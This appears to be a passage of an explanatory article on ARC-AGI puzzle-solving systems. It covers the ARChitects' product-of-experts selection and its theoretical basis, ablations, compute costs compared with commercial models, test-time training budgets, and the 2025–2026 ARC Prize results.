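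Suppose candidate A has probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.02 under three views, and candidate B has 0.3 under all three. A has the higher average, 0.37 against 0.30. But A's product is 0.006 and B's is 0.027, so B ranks higher. (With only two candidates the program would submit both, so the ranking matters only when there are more.)

A wrong grid can score well in one orientation and poorly in another because the model reads grids as text, row by row. A horizontal line is a run of identical tokens, while the tokens of a vertical line are spread over many rows, which makes an error in it easier to miss. The model must also choose the first cells of a grid before it has written the rest, and rotating the task changes which cells come first.

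Franzen and colleagues support the method with a theorem about Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far an estimated distribution Q is from the true one P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)), summed over all possible answers s.

Take the m-th root of the product, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution P̄ satisfies

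KL(P‖P̄) = (average over the views of KL(P‖P_j)) + log Z.

A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the ordinary averages for all answers sum to at most 1. So Z, the sum of the geometric means, is also at most 1, and log Z is at most 0. The combined estimate is therefore at least as close to the truth as the views are on average, and the improvement is larger when the views disagree more.

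The theorem compares the product with the average view, not the best one. A plain average of the probabilities has the same guarantee, because the negative logarithm is convex, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer multiplying to averaging.

Multiplying the probabilities worked best in the experiments. With the same candidates from the 9% search, it gave a final score of 71.6%, compared with 68.8% for taking the lowest probability, 66.6% for averaging and 63.5% for taking the highest. The lowest probability came second, which suggests that one bad view is strong evidence against a candidate. The closest comparison with voting is in the 2024 paper, where Franzen and colleagues also tried choosing the grids most similar to the other candidates. That method scored 66.0% on the 100 held-out public tasks, while the product scored 72.5%.

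Selection limits how much a longer search can improve the score. Lowering the cutoff from 9% to 0.5% put the correct answer among the candidates for another 7.5% of tasks, but raised the final score by only 0.2 points. It also added many more wrong candidates, some of which ranked above the correct ones.

The selection method worked best on Sudoku. The team fine-tuned its smaller model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles and used no test-time training because the rules never change. The system solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles with one guess each, and whenever the correct grid was among the candidates, the method selected it. A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, but an ARC answer is harder to check because the model must also have the right rule.

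### What each step added

The 2025 paper reports the score on the public evaluation set after each part of the system is added.

| Steps so far | NeMo-Minitron 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary fine-tuning, two random samples | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| + test-time training | 44.5% | 40.9% |
| + answers from 16 views | 62.5% | 52.9% |
| + product of experts | 67.6% | 59.5% |
| + depth-first search | 71.6% | 61.4% |

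For the 8B model, test-time training added 26.2 points and the later steps added 27.1. Two thirds of the later gain came from the simplest step, answering under 16 views and keeping the two most probable grids. The 3B model gained almost as much from test-time training (26.0 points) but less from the later steps (20.5). These shares depend on the order of the steps. Franzen and colleagues did not test the later steps without test-time training, and a selection method can help little if the model rarely produces the right grid.

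Akyürek's 8B model, which also started at 18.3%, reached 47.1% with test-time training and voting, slightly more than the ARChitects' 44.5% before they used additional views. The ARChitects' final score is 24.5 points higher than Akyürek's. Part of that gap must come from search and selection, but the two systems also differ in their underlying model, vocabulary and training settings. Neither group tested its selection method on the other's model.

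## What did these scores cost, and how do they compare with later results?

A Kaggle entry in 2024 could use about $10 of computing, and the ARChitects' revised system later solved public tasks for about 2 cents each. Both figures exclude the earlier training and development, which cost far more. Later systems scored much higher, at first by spending hundreds of times as much per task. By the end of 2026, entries that ran within Kaggle's limits also scored above 85%, on a harder set of puzzles.

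### Fitting an 8B model into the Kaggle limit

Each of Kaggle's two T4 processors has 16 GB of memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model fill all of it before training begins. Franzen and colleagues stored the weights at 4 bits, which shrinks them to about 4 GB. Training only an adapter also saved memory, because the training algorithm keeps extra running totals for every parameter it changes. Training normally stores the intermediate results of every layer to compute its updates. The team used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest, though this takes longer. They also had to leave memory for inputs of 8,000 tokens, the minimum needed for the larger puzzles.

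Time was just as limited. The team estimated that training the two adapters, one for each half of the hidden tasks, took 5 hours 20 minutes. That is 6.4 minutes per task on each processor, which left 8 minutes per task for everything else.

The search saved time by using a high cutoff, which the ARChitects put at 17% in their account of their 2025 entry. In the team's later tests, raising the cutoff from 9% to 20% cut the total time for the 400 public tasks from 20 hours 50 minutes to 14 hours 12 minutes and lowered the score only from 71.6% to 70.0%.

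MindsAI may have worked with even less time. Cole and Osman's paper gives a two-hour limit, which would allow 1.2 minutes per task, but the official limit was 12 hours. Neither that paper nor the contest report explains the difference. The two-hour limit may come from an earlier contest, since the paper's experiments don't use the final 2024 entry.

### What the 2-cent figure covers

The 2-cent figure is for the revised system, which Franzen and colleagues ran on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. At their assumed price of 36 cents an hour, the run of 20 hours 50 minutes cost $7.50, so each of the 400 tasks took 3.1 minutes and cost 1.9 cents. Test-time training took 51 seconds of that time, or about a quarter of the cost. The search took 86 seconds, and scoring the candidates took most of the rest. The most thorough search, with a cutoff of 0.5%, would raise the cost to 12 cents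 a task for a gain of 0.2 points.

The calculation leaves out preliminary fine-tuning, which took 98 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor that is much more expensive to rent. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that comes to $245, or 33 times the cost of answering all 400 tasks. Spread over those tasks, it would add 61 cents to each. It makes sense to count this separately, since the team pays for it once and can reuse the model on any number of puzzles. But the full cost of getting 71.6% on these 400 tasks from scratch includes it. The team's smaller model needed only 15 hours of preliminary fine-tuning and 12 seconds of test-time training per task, and scored 61.4%.

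Development took even more computing. Lambda, the cloud-computing company where Hartmann works, lent the ARChitects a server with eight H100s, which they called instrumental in winning. The 2024 and 2025 papers don't report how many hours it ran. The ARChitects' account of their 2025 entry is more detailed. They had 16 H100s for the last two weeks of that contest, or up to 5,376 processor-hours, as well as other machines throughout. A full contest run that year took at most 48 processor-hours on less powerful hardware.

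Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half on the public training tasks and the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks together. The 67 cents is a more complete figure because it covers the whole run and the model had no earlier training. It comes to 0.17 cents for each of the 400 evaluation tasks, though it also excludes the experiments that led to the final design. The 44% score is 28 points below the ARChitects'.

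### Comparing small and large budgets

Chollet and colleagues put the budget for a Kaggle entry at about $10 and the limit on ARC-AGI-Pub, the leaderboard for commercial models, at $10,000, which they describe as roughly 1,000 times more computing. Berman (2024), in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, notes that the $10,000 had to cover 500 tasks, or $20 each. Kaggle's $10 covered 100 tasks, or 10 cents each, so the ARC-AGI-Pub budget per task was about 200 times as large.

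The top scores were still nearly equal, and Chollet and colleagues concluded that beating ARC might not require massive computing power. The comparison somewhat favors the Kaggle entries. Their $10 excludes all work done before the run, while the price of a commercial model normally covers some of its training cost and the developer's profit. The $10,000 was also only an upper limit. Even so, these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 200.

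The organisers expected that program-writing systems would need enormous budgets to score much higher. They estimated that Ryan Greenblatt's method could reach 85% by testing about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and it scored higher than every entry on both leaderboards.

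Published costs for the o3 preview differ by a factor of more than ten. Franzen and colleagues list a score of 82.8% at $17 a task, while Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, gives 75.7% at $200 a task. Both scores come from the cheaper of the two settings OpenAI tested, with 82.8% on the public evaluation set and 75.7% on the semi-private set. The difference in tasks can't explain such a large gap in cost. OpenAI never sold the preview, so any cost had to be an estimate, and the $200 in Berman's 2025 post is probably a later estimate for the same setting.

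| System | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's small transformer | public | 44% | 0.17 cents, including training |
| ARChitects, revised system | public | 71.6% | 2 cents |
| ARChitects, Kaggle entry | private | 53.5% | about 10 cents |
| Berman, 2024 | semi-private | 53.6% | up to $20 |
| o3 preview | public | 82.8% | $17 |
| o3 preview | semi-private | 75.7% | $200 |

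On the public set, o3 scored 11 points higher than the ARChitects' revised system and cost about 900 times as much per task, or over 10,000 times if the $200 figure is right. That premium had shrunk by 2025, when Berman reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 for $8.42 a task by having a model write and improve instructions in English instead of Python programs.

### How much does more test-time training help?

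Test-time training repeats for every task, so it matters how much of it is worth doing. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck measured this in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), using two small models that are not language models. VARC, with 18 million parameters, treats a puzzle as the task of turning one image into another. TRM, with 7 million, refines its answer by passing it through the same small network many times. TRM won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025.

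For each model, the researchers combined five options for prior training, including none, with four test-time training budgets, and tested every combination on the 400 public evaluation tasks. They measured each budget by how many times demonstration pairs were used as training examples, counting repeats and augmented versions. For a task with three pairs, the small budget was about 15,300 examples and the large one about 300,300.

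The larger budget raised the pass@2 score in all 20 comparisons, by a median of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. It took 11 to 15 times as many processor-hours. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between individual scores could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gain in all 20 comparisons.

The table below shows some of the results. The figures in brackets are total hours on an Nvidia A100 for 400 tasks, including any preliminary training.

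| Model and preliminary training | Small test-time budget | Large test-time budget |
|---|---|---|
| VARC, none | 26.1% (12 h) | 34.4% (191 h) |
| VARC, 40 million viewings | 34.9% (99 h) | 39.4% (277 h) |
| TRM, none | 2.4% (10 h) | 10.4% (149 h) |
| TRM, 40 million viewings | 28.0% (52 h) | 33.0% (191 h) |

For both models, preliminary training was the better use of computing power. VARC scored about the same with preliminary training and a small test-time budget as with no preliminary training and a large one, and took half the hours. TRM depended on preliminary training much more than VARC did. TRM's best score under any budget was 19.6% without it and 37.5% with it, while VARC's best was 35.5% without it and 40.0% with it. Raising preliminary training from 40 million viewings to 130 million helped TRM in all eight comparisons but VARC in only four.

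Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also varied the number of augmented versions while keeping the number of viewings fixed. Increasing the number of versions of each task from 51 to 1,001 changed the median score by less than a point for either model. This makes it more plausible that some of the loss in Akyürek et al.'s test without augmentation came from fewer updates. The evidence is indirect, because even 51 versions provide plenty of variety.

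Even with the small budget, VARC, one of the small models, took nearly two minutes per task on an A100. That is more than twice as long as test-time training took for the ARChitects' 8B model on a consumer card. The 8B model needed only 64 updates, perhaps because a language model that has already learned a lot has less to gain from longer training. This explanation is untested, since nobody has run the same budget experiment on a 2024 entry.

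### The 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2

In 2025 ARC Prize moved its contest to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. Entrants had 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 processors for 240 hidden tasks, or an average of 12 minutes of one processor's time per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the contest, gives a top score of 24% at 20 cents a task.

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, won with 24.03%. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the system as following the ARChitects' design. NVARC used a model of at most four billion parameters, half the size of the ARChitects', and trained a separate adapter for each task. It put more effort into preliminary fine-tuning, with 3.26 million augmented samples, many from synthetic puzzles. The ARChitects came second with 16.5%, and MindsAI, now competing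 with the company Tufa Labs, came third with 12.6%. All three entries used test-time training.

The 2024 method scored much lower on the new puzzles. The ARChitects first entered an improved version of their old system, with a better model, separate training for each task and a search that ran 4.7 times as fast. The faster search let them lower the cutoff from 17% to 7%, and they scored candidates under 32 views instead of eight. This version scored 16.9% on the contest leaderboard, compared with 56.5% for the late 2024 run on the original private set.

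The team traced part of the problem to writing a grid one cell at a time. A model that works this way cannot revise its first guess, which is a disadvantage on puzzles where the whole output has to fit together. Trying several rotations had helped in 2024 but was no longer enough. For the final entry, the team switched to a masked diffusion model, which predicts all the cells at once and then repeatedly revises the grid. They still retrained it on each task, for 128 steps.

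Commercial models scored higher at a higher price. ARC Prize (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a task and a system by the startup Poetiq at 54% for $30. By mid-2026, several systems built on commercial models had reached about 85% or more. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) presents one that scored 87.8% at $3.98 a task, and lists others that scored between 84.6% and 95.1% at $6.94 to $13.62 a task. The 87.8% comes from the public tasks, which the underlying model may have seen in training, so the system could score lower on hidden ones.

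### Reasoning models and the 2026 results

During 2026, small reasoning models became good enough to compete with test-time training within Kaggle's limits. Nguyen and Trinh compared the two approaches on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using the contest's hardware and 12-hour limit.

| Model | Method during the run | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's released 4B model | retraining on each task | 29.0% |
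| The same model after more fine-tuning | retraining on each task | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | long reasoning | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | long reasoning, with a program checker | 56.7% |

The gaps are large compared with the variation between runs, which Nguyen and Trinh estimated at a standard deviation of 1.9 points for the NVARC model. They had too few runs to estimate it for the other two. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of test-time training, because the reasoning models are newer and far larger, with 27 billion and 125 billion parameters, and nobody tested whether retraining them on each task would help. It does show that long reasoning, which in 2024 required an expensive commercial model, can now run on the contest machine. Without the time limit, the smaller Qwen model scored 42.4% in ARC Prize's test, at 45 cents a task.

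The same paper gives another reason to doubt the value of synthetic puzzles. Further fine-tuning on 1,920 real tasks improved the NVARC model, but adding synthetic tasks to that training never improved it more, even when all 95,993 were included. NVARC had already trained on a large synthetic collection, so this may only mean that more examples of that kind added little.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined NVARC with their own program search, which uses no neural network and processes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes. The combination scored 31.5% on Kaggle's leaderboard, only 2.6 points above the average that Nguyen and Trinh measured for NVARC's released model, so a good run could explain much of the improvement.

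ARC Prize released the final results on 4 December 2026, and they were far higher than any of these. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score for Chen. If a full run cost about as much as in 2025, Chen's system solved tasks for around 20 cents each, a small fraction of what the commercial systems with similar scores cost a few months earlier.

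It is less clear how much of this success is due to test-time training. Faisal credits "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" for the year's progress but does not say which of the winning teams retrained a model on each task. "Test-time adaptation" could refer to such retraining or to a model that reasons at length and revises its answers with its parameters fixed. Nguyen and Trinh's best result came from the second approach, so a high score within the Kaggle limit is not by itself evidence that a team retrained its model.
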